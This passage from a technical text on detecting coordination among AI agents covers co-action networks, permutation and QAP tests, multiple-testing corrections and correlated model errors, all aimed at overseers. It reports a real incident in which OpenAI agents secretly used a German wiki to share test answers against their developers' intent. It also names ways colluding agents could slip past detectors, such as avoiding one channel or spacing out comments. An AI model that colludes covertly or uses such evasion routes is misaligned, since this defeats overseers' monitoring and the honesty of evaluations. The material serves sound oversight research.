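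The analyst sets γ, and larger values produce smaller communities. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) linked agents on Moltbook that had posted in the same topic forum. The usual γ of 1 gave a few very large communities, so the paper used 2 instead. This gave 79 communities, though the largest still contained 7,291 of about 10,000 agents.

### Merging five kinds of co-action

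Most earlier studies used one kind of co-action, or several kinds separately. Mannocci and colleagues wanted to know what happens when an analyst combines them. They compared four approaches:

- **Separate channels:** find communities in each of the five networks and compare the results.
- **Union:** link two accounts if they have a link on at least one channel.
- **Intersection:** link two accounts only if they have a link on all five.
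- **Multiplex:** keep the five networks as layers and search all of them at once.

They ran each approach with Louvain and with a second algorithm, Infomap, which models a random walk along the links and finds areas where the walk tends to stay.

| Approach | Accounts, election | Communities, election (Louvain / Infomap) | Accounts, Russian data | Communities, Russian data (Louvain / Infomap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
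| Separate channels (lowest to highest) | 16,071–18,741 | 23–186 / 65–351 | 203–4,874 | 21–679 / 26–663 |
| Union, adding link weights | 39,646 | 169 / 425 | 6,921 | 790 / 763 |
| Intersection | 257 | 27 / 43 | 6 | 3 / 3 |
| Multiplex | same layers as above | 180 / 124 | same layers as above | 798 / 762 |

Intersection kept fewer than 1% of the accounts that union kept in the election data. In the Russian data, it kept only three pairs of accounts from an operation with 3,293 accounts. The accounts that pass are probably very closely coordinated, but the method misses nearly all the others. An account missing from any one channel can't pass, so the least used channel limits how many accounts intersection can find. In the Russian data, only 203 accounts had links from shared replies after filtering, so intersection could have found at most 203. A group of AI agents could evade this method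 by staying off just one of the channels.

Union has the opposite problem, since one channel is enough to link two accounts. In one version, the researchers added up the similarities from different channels, giving each channel the same nominal weight. But the average similarity was 0.92 for links from shared domains and 0.17 for links from shared mentions, so a shared-domain link added, on average, more than five times as much to a pair's total. In the other two versions, they counted the number of channels or ignored weights altogether. All three versions gave similar communities, so in these data merging the channels mattered more than the choice of weights.

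In the multiplex approach, each account has a copy in every layer in which it appears. The algorithm links copies of the same account, then looks for communities of copies. A community can therefore include retweet links among some accounts and hashtag links among others. The analyst chooses the strength of the links between copies. At zero, the algorithm treats each layer separately, and at a very high value, each account ends up in the same community in every layer. The researchers used 0.1 for Louvain and 0.15 for Infomap, and left other values for later work. Multiplex analysis avoids adding up the channels, but it still requires choosing how strongly to link them, and nobody has tested how much that choice changes these results.

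The value of merging channels depends on how much they differ. Mannocci and colleagues counted two communities as the same if their overlap was at least 0.5. To calculate overlap, they took the fraction of each community's members that also belonged to the other, then the harmonic mean of the two fractions. If a community of 100 accounts and one of 120 have 60 accounts in common, the fractions are 0.6 and 0.5, and the overlap is 0.55. They would count as the same community even though 40 accounts in the first and 60 in the second are not in both.

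By this measure, shared retweets and shared mentions produced the same communities in the election data, counting only communities of more than 200 accounts found with Louvain. Shared retweets had no communities in common with shared replies and only one in common with shared domains. A stricter comparison of the full groupings gave retweets and mentions a score of only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, the highest for any two channels.

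Of the pairs linked by retweets, 71% were also linked by mentions. This overlap may be partly because both record the same behaviour. A retweet names the original author, and if that counts as a mention in the data, each shared retweet also produces a shared mention.

With Louvain, union lost more of the communities found in the separate channels than the multiplex approach, which lost only one or two. This held in both data sets. But with Infomap on the election data, union lost only one community, while the multiplex approach put nearly all accounts into a few enormous clusters. An analyst who had used only Infomap, and only on the election data, would have concluded that union was the better method.

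### How well the groups matched a known operation

Finding more communities is only useful if they are real. The Russian data allow a check, because the platform had identified the accounts in the operation. With Louvain, the multiplex approach found 40 communities of coordinated accounts, which Mannocci and colleagues describe as substantially more than union found. When they counted only communities that also appeared in the separate channels, the difference was small, with 15 for multiplex and 12 for union. With Infomap, the two approaches found similar numbers.

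A higher number of communities doesn't necessarily mean that a method found more of the operation, because an algorithm can split one group into several. The multiplex approach may also count an account more than once, since its three largest Infomap communities in the Russian data had 8,902 members in total, in a network of 6,921 accounts. An overseer would find it more useful to know what share of the 3,293 accounts each approach found and how many innocent accounts it flagged, but the study doesn't report either figure.

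Nearly all the large communities consisted almost entirely of accounts from the operation or almost entirely of control accounts. This shows that the methods seldom mixed the two kinds of account, and Mannocci and colleagues take it as confirmation that all the approaches work. However, many large communities contained only control accounts. With Louvain, the three largest multiplex communities had 1,020, 922 and 905 members, and every member of the second was a control account. In one version of union, the three largest communities were each at least 97% control accounts. Without the labels, an analyst could not have told from the network which of these communities was the Russian operation.

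The data also contain more posts per account for the operation (about 555) than for the controls (58), partly because collection from the controls was capped at 100 messages a day. Accounts that post more have more chances to match, so they are more likely to reach a minimum number of shared actions. In the channel for shared links, the filters removed 90% of control accounts and 77% of the operation's accounts. Some of that gap may come from posting volume instead of coordination. The filters also removed most of the known coordinated accounts from this channel before the search for communities began.

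The study shows that how an analyst merges channels can completely change which groups appear, and that no single kind of co-action could replace the others. It gives some support for keeping channels in separate layers when using Louvain. It doesn't show that the multiplex approach is better in general, because its advantage depended on the algorithm, and only one data set, from one platform, had labels to check the results against.

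### Joint actions on Moltbook

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its data cover 30 days of public activity on Moltbook, from 28 January to 26 February 2026, with 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. It looks for sudden bursts of attention, whereas the Twitter studies compared whole histories of actions. A coordination episode occurs when at least five agents act on the same post or comment within ten minutes, and overlapping periods merge into one episode. *MoltGraph* links two agents if they took part in at least one episode together.

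They report 5,479 episodes on posts, with an average of 8.8 agents and a length of about four minutes, and 13 episodes on comments, with an average of 4.15 agents. The 4.15 average must contain an error or come from a different definition, because every episode should have at least five agents.

Under the definition, an agent can take part by commenting or upvoting, but in practice the episodes must consist almost entirely of comments. According to Price and colleagues, Moltbook's public interface shows how many votes a post received but not who cast them. The MoltGraph totals are consistent with this. The data contain 158,924 engagement links of all kinds, slightly fewer than the posts and comments combined, so few if any of the links can be upvotes. The data would therefore not reveal a group of agents that only upvoted one another's posts.

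Linking agents by joint actions can pick out different pairs than linking them by direct contact. The agents Subtext and cybercentry commented on 211 of the same posts, more than any other pair, but they are not among the ten pairs with the most direct replies. They wrote about 3,900 comments between them, and two agents that comment this much will often comment on the same post by chance. Another pair, moltalphahk and ahmiao, stands out on both measures: they replied to each other 260 times and commented on 131 of the same posts.

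In Price and colleagues' network, which links agents by shared forums, all 14 agents in one cluster promoted the cryptocurrency Nano. Most pairs in the cluster were linked, and several of the agents had names beginning with "XNO", Nano's symbol. The method clearly picked out a real group, but the network can't show whether the agents had one owner or several owners who liked the same currency.

### How much a large episode should count

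Five agents that comment on an obscure post within minutes of each other may well have a connection. Fifty agents that comment on a popular post probably don't, or at least most pairs among them don't. An analyst therefore has to decide how much an episode adds to the link between each pair that took part. Mukherjee and colleagues use this formula:

w_ij = Σ_E log(1 + |E|)

The sum runs over all episodes E that included both agents, and |E| is the number of agents in the episode. The stated purpose of the logarithm is to reduce the weight of large swarms. It does so only relative to a weight proportional to episode size, and each pair still gets more from a large episode than from a small one. A pair in an episode of 50 agents gets log(51), which is about 3.6 times the log(3) that two agents acting alone would get, whatever the base of the logarithm. That pair gets about 2.2 times as much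 as a pair in an episode of five agents, the smallest the definition allows.

Price and colleagues faced the same problem with forums of different sizes. The general forum was so large that 62% of all possible pairs of agents had a link. They considered three weights for a shared forum with k posting agents: 1, 1 / (k − 1), and 2 / (k × (k − 1)). They chose the second, because posting in the same forum of five agents is better evidence of a relationship than posting in the same "town square" of 5,000. Applied to episodes, the weights for each pair are:

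| Agents in the episode | Plain count | log(1 + size) | 1 / (size − 1) | 2 / (size × (size − 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.79 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1 | 3.93 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |

The difference grows across the whole network because larger episodes contain many more pairs. An episode of five agents contains 10 pairs, and one of 50 contains 1,225. With the logarithm, the larger episode adds about 270 times as much total weight as the smaller one. With 1 / (size − 1), it adds ten times as much, in proportion to the number of agents. With the last formula, every episode adds the same total weight.

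The choice of weight can reverse a ranking. Suppose agents A and B shared three episodes of five agents each, while C and D shared two episodes of 50. The logarithm scores A and B at 5.4 and C and D at 7.9, so C and D look closer. With 1 / (size − 1), the scores are 0.75 and 0.04, which puts A and B first, as does a plain count of shared episodes. An overseer who used the logarithm would start with C and D, even though they are more likely to have appeared together only because their episodes were large.

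Dividing by size can also hide large campaigns. A real campaign may involve 50 agents, and each pair would get very little weight from any one episode. If the same 50 agents appeared together in 20 episodes, each pair would reach only 0.41, less than a pair that shared two episodes of five agents. An analyst who suspects large campaigns should look for whole groups that appear together repeatedly, rather than rely on pair weights.

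### Changing the definition of an episode

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their analysis, varying the minimum number of agents and the time limit. For each definition of coordination, they compared coordinated posts with other posts made in the same forum at about the same time. Early engagement is the number of comments and upvotes in the first five days. Exposure measures how visible a post was in 31 snapshots of Moltbook's feeds.

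| Minimum agents | Time limit (minutes) | Episodes on posts | Extra early engagement | Extra exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7,485 | 487% | 185% |
| 3 | 10 | 5,010 | 436% | 166% |
| 5 | 5 | 3,040 | 413% | 126% |
| 5 | 10 | 5,479 | 506% | 243% |
| 7 | 5 | 3,211 | 402% | 112% |
| 7 | 10 | 2,058 | 352% | 102% |

A stricter definition can produce more episodes. With a time limit of ten minutes, raising the minimum from three agents to five increases the number of episodes from 5,010 to 5,479. With a limit of five minutes, raising the minimum from five agents to seven increases the number from 3,040 to 3,211. A longer time limit reduces the number when the minimum is three or seven agents, but increases it when the minimum is five.

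Merging could explain some of the increase in episodes when the minimum number of agents rises. A post with a steady flow of comments might count as one long episode when the minimum is three agents, but as two short ones when the minimum is five and only its two busiest moments reach it. Raising the minimum can therefore increase the number of episodes, though not the number of posts that have one. The study doesn't report whether merging is the reason. Until that is known, the number of episodes is a poor measure of how much coordination there was on Moltbook.

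Coordinated posts had more engagement and exposure under all six definitions, which supports the direction of the result, but the size of the difference is less certain. The default definition, with five agents and ten minutes, gives the highest figure in each column, and the paper's summary uses these figures.

The engagement result is also partly circular. A post counts as coordinated because at least five agents acted on it within a few minutes, and in most cases those actions would also count as early engagement. A post that many agents liked for its content would qualify as coordinated too. Exposure is measured from separate data, which avoids the direct overlap, but an interesting post would both draw comments and get a place in the feed. Mukherjee and colleagues describe both results as associations and don't claim that coordination caused the extra attention.

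Many of the episodes also depended on accounts linked to the platform itself. One X handle, belonging to Moltbook's creator, was linked to 2,328 agents, about a fifth of those in the data, while no other handle was linked to more than four. The researchers attribute this concentration to maintenance and testing. When they excluded this system-linked activity, the number of posts classified as coordinated fell by more than half, from 5,479 to 2,375. The extra engagement fell to 365% and the extra exposure to 105%.

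### Labels taken from spam flags

Mukherjee and colleagues had no confirmed cases of coordination to train or test a detector on, so they built substitute labels from Moltbook's moderation. A post or comment gets a positive label if Moltbook marked it as spam and it attracted a burst of activity from several agents. An agent gets a positive label if it repeatedly joined such bursts on several targets.

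They call these labels weak because Moltbook's spam marks may be late, incomplete or biased, and no person checked the results. An agent without a positive label isn't necessarily innocent. A detector could do well on these labels by learning to imitate the spam filter and the burst rule. Finding a group that wrote sensible comments, or one that spaced its comments out, would not improve its score. For example, five agents that comment on a post at six-minute intervals take 24 minutes, which is too long to count as an episode.

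The burst rule can also miss much cruder campaigns. *When Agents Talk*, the study of harmful content on Moltbook, describes two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, that published 7,179 posts on 31 January 2026, including 4,999 in a single minute. It concludes that one operator probably controlled both. A rule that requires five agents to act on one target would not detect these posts, because only two accounts took part and each post was a new target. A co-action network based on post text would have linked the two accounts, since they published the same messages.

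## Testing a suspected tie against chance

Five agents may comment on the same Moltbook post within ten minutes because they planned to, or because hundreds of agents happened to be reading the feed. To distinguish these cases, an analyst needs a null model, which describes what the data would look like without coordination, including how often such bursts would occur. The analyst then checks whether the real data differ from the null model by more than chance would explain.

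### Permutation tests

Suppose agents A and B were each active on 10 of the last 30 days, and shared 7 of those days. If B's days had nothing to do with A's, the two would share 3.3 days on average. To find out how unusual 7 is, the analyst can leave A's days alone, scatter B's 10 days over the month at random, count the shared days, and repeat this many times. This is a permutation test. Its result is a p-value, the probability of an overlap at least as large as the real one if the null model is true:

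p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Here m is the number of shuffles, and b is the number that match or exceed the real overlap. If 4 of 999 shuffles reach 7 days, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, which means accepting a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Adding one to both numbers counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using b/m instead can produce false positives that no later correction can remove. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if none of them has any effect. Adding one also means that with 999 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.001, however strong the evidence is.

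The result depends on which days the analyst shuffles B's activity among. If the operator runs these agents only on weekdays, and the month had 22 weekdays, B's days should be shuffled only among those 22. An overlap of 7 then has a p-value of about 0.046 instead of 0.005, because the shared schedule accounts for much of the overlap. The schedule is a common cause of both agents' activity, and an analyst who doesn't know about it will use the wrong null model.

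### Why pairs in a network are not independent

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether agents that message each other more also exchange more files. For 20 agents, the log gives a message count and a file count for each of 190 pairs. Each agent belongs to 19 pairs, so one talkative agent raises 19 of the message counts. An ordinary significance test would treat the pairs as 190 separate observations, although they provide much less independent evidence than that.

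The Quadratic Assignment Procedure, or QAP, is a permutation test for this situation. The analyst writes the message counts as a table with one row and one column for each agent, does the same for files, and then:

1. computes the correlation between the two tables;
2. shuffles the agents' names on one table, so that each agent's row and column move together;
3. computes the correlation again;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and works out the p-value as before.

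The shuffled table still has the same talkative agents and clusters. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) explains that shuffling breaks only the relationship between the two tables. *Dynamics of Human Social Networks* (2013) used QAP in a study of tie strength to relate people's weekly interactions to their ratings of how close they were and to the places they shared.

Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, simulated networks of 20 actors in which the factor under test had no effect on the number of contacts, so a sound test should give false alarms about 5% of the time. An ordinary test that ignored differences between actors gave false alarms in 74% of one set of simulations and 90% of another. When they compared the same statistic with its values in shuffled networks, the rates were 5% and 6%.

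A shuffling test can still miss real effects, though. When the factor did have an effect, the test detected it in at most 32% of the simulations. This rose to at least 99.9% when the model also included how active each actor was as a sender and as a receiver. Shuffling also doesn't always keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. In one set of simulations where the factor was correlated with another factor, some versions of the test had a false-alarm rate of about 15%. An analyst of agents' logs should therefore account for each agent's overall activity as well as shuffling the names.

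QAP also needs enough agents. In a single run of a four-agent team, the names have only 24 possible orders, so p can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.042. Shuffling the names separately within each of two runs gives 576 combinations, so an analyst of small teams should combine runs.

### Shuffling events or shuffling names

An analyst can shuffle the raw events in the log instead of the names on a finished network. Biologists who study animal networks have used both methods. In *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis*, Farine (2017) found with simulated data that shuffling the raw observations could correct for bias that arises when a researcher is more likely to see some animals than others.

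Shuffling events and shuffling names test different null hypotheses. Shuffling events tests whether the animals met at random. Shuffling names keeps the network as it is and tests whether its structure is related to something else, such as kinship. Farine and Carter (2021), in *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, found false-alarm rates above 30% in some simulations when they shuffled events to test for such a relationship. They brought the rate down to 5% by shuffling events to estimate how much contact chance alone would produce, subtracting that from the observed contact, and then shuffling names.

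In most agent deployments, operators assign agents to tasks, and agents on the same task interact more. Shuffling the events would therefore give a significant result whether or not any agents were colluding. A useful null model for collusion has to keep the structure the operator created.

### The wiki incident

In September 2026, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had been using an almost abandoned German-language wiki as a message board. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (collusion.wiki), describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

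The agents were working on timed web research tasks, usually with five questions each. They had plenty of time for the first question, then a long break, and then very little time for each of the others. An agent that already had an answer could post it for agents that had not reached that question yet. The developers had meant the agents to read the internet but not write to it, so Von Arx and colleagues call this collusion.

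The agents first posted successfully on 24 May and initially mostly shared lists of useful links. On 16 June their activity jumped and they began to write to one another directly. Meanwhile, a volunteer moderator was deleting their pages. The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after the first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI, and returned only briefly in early July. After Reuters reported the incident, OpenAI confirmed it and described it as misalignment, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

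The number of posts varies by source. The figure of 18,000 covers several wikis. *More than Independent* (2026) puts the edits on the main wiki at about 17,000, while Nolan gives more than 15,000. The public dataset contains 14,591 revisions (saved versions of pages). The main wiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, so some short messages are lost. The researchers also had no access to the agents' private reasoning.

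Even so, the incident is a rare chance to try a statistical test on agents that colluded without an experimenter telling them to. The posts leave little doubt that many agents shared answers, so a test for coordination should detect this. But the dataset doesn't list which pairs colluded, so we can't use it to measure how many of them a method would catch.

### Circular pair selection

Murtuza tested the dataset for coordination by looking for pairs of edits made to the same page within a short time, a method similar to the one used to build time-window networks from social media data. The test counts the pairs whose edits have different authors, then repeatedly shuffles the authors' names among the edits and recounts. If the agents were coordinating, the real count should be higher than most of the shuffled counts.

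The first version of the test seemed to show this, with a p-value of about 0.0005, because the program had already used the real names to remove every pair by a single author. All 2,286,667 remaining candidate pairs were therefore certain to have different authors.

A small example shows why the shuffles could not match the real count. Suppose a page has four edits, two by agent A and one each by B and C. These form six pairs, and the program removes the one in which both edits are A's, leaving five pairs with different authors. When the analyst shuffles the names, A's two edits are equally likely to land on any of the six pairs. The count stays at five only if they land on the removed pair, and otherwise drops to four. The real count is therefore the highest possible, and with thousands of pages a shuffle will practically never equal it. Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the number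 of cross-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs.

The corrected test selected pairs without using the names. Its main version covered 606 agents with at least five edits each and left out a few very busy pages. Of 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) had different authors, a significantly lower share than in the shuffled data. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page, so same-agent pairs were more common than chance would produce. The test showed no sign of coordination between agents. The direction was the same whether Murtuza included all agents or only those with at least ten edits.

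Both p-values are the lowest that the test can return. With 2,000 shuffles, the minimum is 1/2,001, or 0.0004998, which is the first result. The corrected test looks for differences in both directions, which doubles the minimum to 2/2,001, or 0.0009995, the second result. A programming mistake and a real pattern in the data therefore gave p-values that look about equally convincing, and neither value shows how strong the pattern was.

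### Limits of the corrected test

The corrected test could hardly have found coordination. If all 606 agents had made the same number of edits, only about one in 600 of the shuffled pairs, or 45 of 27,162, would have the same author. The other 99.8% would have different authors, and the share in the real data could not be much higher. The real data contained 3,110 same-agent pairs. An agent that saves a page five times in one day produces ten of them, so ordinary editing could account for the result even if the agents were also passing answers to one another. Murtuza warns that the test has limited power to detect coordination and is simpler than a full QAP.

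Merging an agent's successive edits to a page before the test would remove much of this effect. But the test also treats each name as one agent, so it would still give wrong results if several agents shared a name or one agent used several. This is a concern here because roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher.

### Hub pages

The corrected test left out eight hub pages, which are pages that nearly every visitor edits, such as a front page or a test page. Including them raised the number of candidate pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, and the share of pairs with different authors from 88.55% to 95.17%.

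So few pages can have this effect because the number of pairs of agents grows much faster than the number of edits, as in the large episodes on Moltbook. Most of these pairs are weak evidence of a tie, since two agents may both edit the front page simply because they both arrived there.

However, the front page was also one of the most important pages in the incident. It probably had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents, and the moderator restored it at least nine times after agents overwrote it. Murtuza first removed the hub pages from every analysis, which also removed many of the agents' messages. The final version left the hub pages out of the pair test but kept them when counting messages. An analyst can do the same with any deployment that has a shared notice board, because two agents' presence on the board is weak evidence of a tie, but the board may still contain messages between them.

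### The agents' own vocabulary

Murtuza also searched the text of the edits for communication. The first search used general words such as "message", "send" and "reply", and found only 33 communicative revisions out of 13,692. Murtuza then read a sample of the posts and found that the agents used other words. Of the stored revisions, 2,868 contained "relay", 3,058 referred to the numbered rounds of the task, and 3,592 ended with a line giving the agent's name. Many revisions contained more than one of these signs. A search based on this vocabulary found 4,320 communicative revisions, or 31.6%.

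Murtuza then read 132 of the 4,320 messages and found at least one of the more distinctive terms in each. This suggests that few of the messages matched by accident, but it doesn't show how many the new search missed. A vocabulary taken from this wiki may also fail elsewhere, because words like "round" and "relay" came from the agents' particular task.

In the same log, joint editing showed mainly agents working on their own pages, while the content of the messages showed widespread sharing of answers. Both can be true, but an overseer who recorded only who edited what, and when, would have found no sign of coordination with this test. Giving the content channel more weight would not have helped as long as the search found only 33 messages.

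A count of zero on a channel may result from a processing error, so it needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence of no contact. Murtuza initially put each of the agents' edits in the first category it fitted, and so many went into the broadest category that four others had none. Similarly, none of the 5,217 recorded deletions matched a page at first, because page names had a prefix in one file but not in the other. After a correction, 3,969 matched.

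### When only a few pairs coordinate

Murtuza's pair test produces one number for all the agents together. A test like this works best when many agents behave the same way, and it can easily miss a small group.

53 different agents recreated pages that the moderator had deleted, but the average change in revisions doesn't show this. On average, a page had 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before, which looks as if the agents gave up. Part of this fall is automatic, because someone has to write a page before the moderator can delete it.

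For a larger example, suppose 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, each with a 5% chance of contact on a given day. About 24,975 pairs will then be in contact, and chance alone will typically shift this total by about 154. If five agents form a secret group and all contact one another, they add only nine or ten links, which is too few to notice in the total.

An analyst can instead use a scan test, which searches for a small group with unusually many links among its members. *Community Detection in Random Networks* (2013) shows that combining this with a total degree test, which simply counts the links in the network, is close to the best possible. A follow-up paper, *Community Detection in Sparse Random Networks* (2013), gives conditions for networks with few links under which the total degree test is useless but a form of the scan test still works.

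Whether a group stands out depends on how many such groups would arise by chance. If N agents have links at random with probability p, the expected number of groups of n agents that are all linked to one another is

C(N, n) × p^(n(n−1)/2)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n agents from N, and the exponent is the number of pairs among them. With 1,000 agents and a 5% chance of contact between any two, the expected number of fully connected groups is 0.8 for groups of five and 0.00004 for groups of six. Chance would therefore be a plausible explanation for a secret group of five but a very unlikely one for a group of six. In a real deployment, though, agents on the same task routinely form fully connected groups, and the scan test would find those too unless the null model accounted for the operator's teams.

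Another approach is to test every pair and look at all the p-values together. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* starts with a psychologist who runs 250 tests and gets 11 results below 0.05, fewer than the 12 or 13 that chance alone would give. Higher criticism compares the number of low p-values with the number expected by chance. It can show that some pairs probably coordinate even when no single pair stands out, but it doesn't identify them.

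### Half a million pairs

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent pairs if colluding pairs are rare enough. Suppose 10 of the 499,500 pairs collude. A detector finds 99% of colluding pairs and has a false-alarm rate of 1%:

- colluding pairs flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- innocent pairs flagged: 499,490 × 0.01 = 4,994.9

The test flags about 5,005 pairs, of which about 10 are real. An overseer who investigated them in random order would check roughly 500 pairs for each real one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 50,000 before half the flagged pairs were real. Jones and colleagues' model of closest friends on Facebook had a false-alarm rate of 6%.

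Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about computer security. He imagined a network that recorded a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. This is the same proportion as the 10 colluding pairs, 2 in 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught only 70% of them. The false-alarm rate therefore matters much more than the share of intrusions caught. Axelsson expected security staff to soon learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false.

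Collusion is easier to detect if the 10 pairs are all the pairs within a group of five agents. If the detector's mistakes are independent, it will flag all 10 pairs about 90% of the time. Its 4,995 false alarms will be scattered across the network, with only about a 4% chance that they include every pair among any four agents. The overseer could therefore look for groups and ignore isolated pairs. But mistakes about pairs are usually not independent, for the same reason that QAP is necessary. One talkative agent may cause hundreds of false alarms, and an innocent team may look suspicious as a whole. Looking for groups would also miss 10 separate pairs.

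An overseer can also use the detector just to choose which pairs to examine more closely. Checks that take more work, such as reading the messages or monitoring the models' internal states, might be practical for 5,005 pairs but not for half a million.

### Correcting for many tests

Statisticians deal with large numbers of tests by requiring stronger evidence from each one. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 499,500 pairs, 0.05 becomes about 0.0000001. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. But a permutation test would need almost 10 million shuffles before any pair could reach the corrected level, so no pair could reach it with Murtuza's 2,000.

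For joint actions, an analyst can calculate the p-value directly instead of shuffling. Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, use a formula for the probability that two actors have X items in common by chance:

P(X) = C(N_A, X) × C(N − N_A, N_B − X) / C(N, N_B)

N is the total number of items, and N_A and N_B are the numbers of items that actors A and B have. Suppose a wiki has 1,000 pages and every agent edits 20 of them. Two agents that choose pages independently will share 0.4 pages on average.

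| Pages in common | Probability for an innocent pair | Innocent pairs expected among 499,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.0063 | 3,100 |
| 4 or more | 0.00046 | 230 |
| 5 or more | 0.000024 | 12 |
| 6 or more | 0.0000009 | 0.5 |
| 7 or more | 0.00000003 | 0.01 |

Without a correction, a pair with three shared pages counts as significant, and about 3,100 innocent pairs have at least that many. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to seven, which practically no innocent pair reaches. But it misses every colluding pair with six or fewer shared pages, even though six is 15 times the number expected by chance.

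A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged pairs that are innocent. The analyst ranks the pairs from the lowest p-value to the highest, and finds the last pair whose p-value is no higher than

0.05 × rank / number of tests

The analyst then flags that pair and every pair ranked above it. The limit at rank 10 is 0.000001. If 10 colluding pairs each have six pages in common, their p-values of 0.0000009 are just below that limit, so this method flags all of them and Bonferroni flags none. The method would still miss them if they had only five pages in common.

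The two corrections can give very different networks from real data. Tumminello and colleagues linked films that had actors in common, which gave 2.9 million links. The Bonferroni correction kept only 1% of these, while false discovery rate control kept 7%. When they rewired the data at random, the Bonferroni network was empty, so it produced no false links in that test. *Core of communities in bipartite networks* (2017), which used both methods, notes that Bonferroni usually misses many real links.

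Neither correction helps if the null model is wrong. The formula accounts for how many pages each agent edits, but it treats all pages as equally popular. Two agents are much more likely to both edit a popular page than an obscure one, so their p-value will be too low if they share several popular pages. Tumminello and colleagues avoided this by testing items of equal popularity separately where they had enough data. They could not do this for the films, so they expected some false links.

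An overseer can also reduce the number of tests. With a shortlist of 50 pairs, the Bonferroni level is 0.001, and four pages in common are enough instead of seven. The overseer will miss colluding pairs that aren't on the list. The list also has to come from evidence that the test doesn't use, such as a tip from an operator or a different channel. If the overseer picks the 50 pairs with the most pages in common, and then tests whether they have unusually many, the test is circular in the same way as Murtuza's first one.

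## Agents that act alike with little or no contact

A low p-value shows that two agents act alike more often than the null model predicts, but not why. Their similar behavior may have a common cause even if they have never been in contact, in which case an overseer can accuse innocent agents. They may also be coordinating with so few messages that a tie-strength score misses them, and the overseer can then overlook them.

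### A shared bulletin

Suppose two purchasing agents each decide every morning whether to buy from a certain supplier. On half the days, both read a bulletin that recommends it. Each agent chooses the supplier with probability 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on the others. They decide separately and never exchange a message. These are the expected results over 100 days:

| | Both choose the supplier | Only one does | Neither does |
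|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days with a bulletin | 40.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 50 days without | 0.5 | 9 | 40.5 |
| All 100 days | 41 | 18 | 41 |

Each agent chooses the supplier on half of all days, so if their choices were unrelated, both would choose it on 25 days instead of 41. The correlation between their choices is

(0.41 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

The correlation disappears once the analyst accounts for the bulletin. On bulletin days, each agent chooses the supplier 90% of the time and both choose it 81% of the time, which is the rate expected if they choose independently (0.9 × 0.9). Their choices are also independent on the other days. A permutation test that shuffled choices across all 100 days would still almost certainly find a significant link, and a co-action network would probably connect the two agents.

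### Language models that make the same mistakes

Agents that run on the same model have far more in common than agents that only read the same bulletin, and even different models often behave alike. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers usually compare their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

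A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An overseer may therefore not know that two agents' similar behavior has a common cause.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found the pattern from the bulletin example in real data. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and those of two different models 0.59. But the correlation between copies on the same question in the same run was close to zero. Copies tended to be wrong about the same questions by the same amount, while the remaining variation in their answers was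 unrelated from one copy to another.

It follows that agreement among many copies is weak evidence. If N copies have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. For 30 copies and a correlation of 0.906, that is 1.1.

Language models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors, but not always by much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used models' internal activations to judge whether claims were true. The correlation of errors was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.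 The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another method of reading the activations, this share was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

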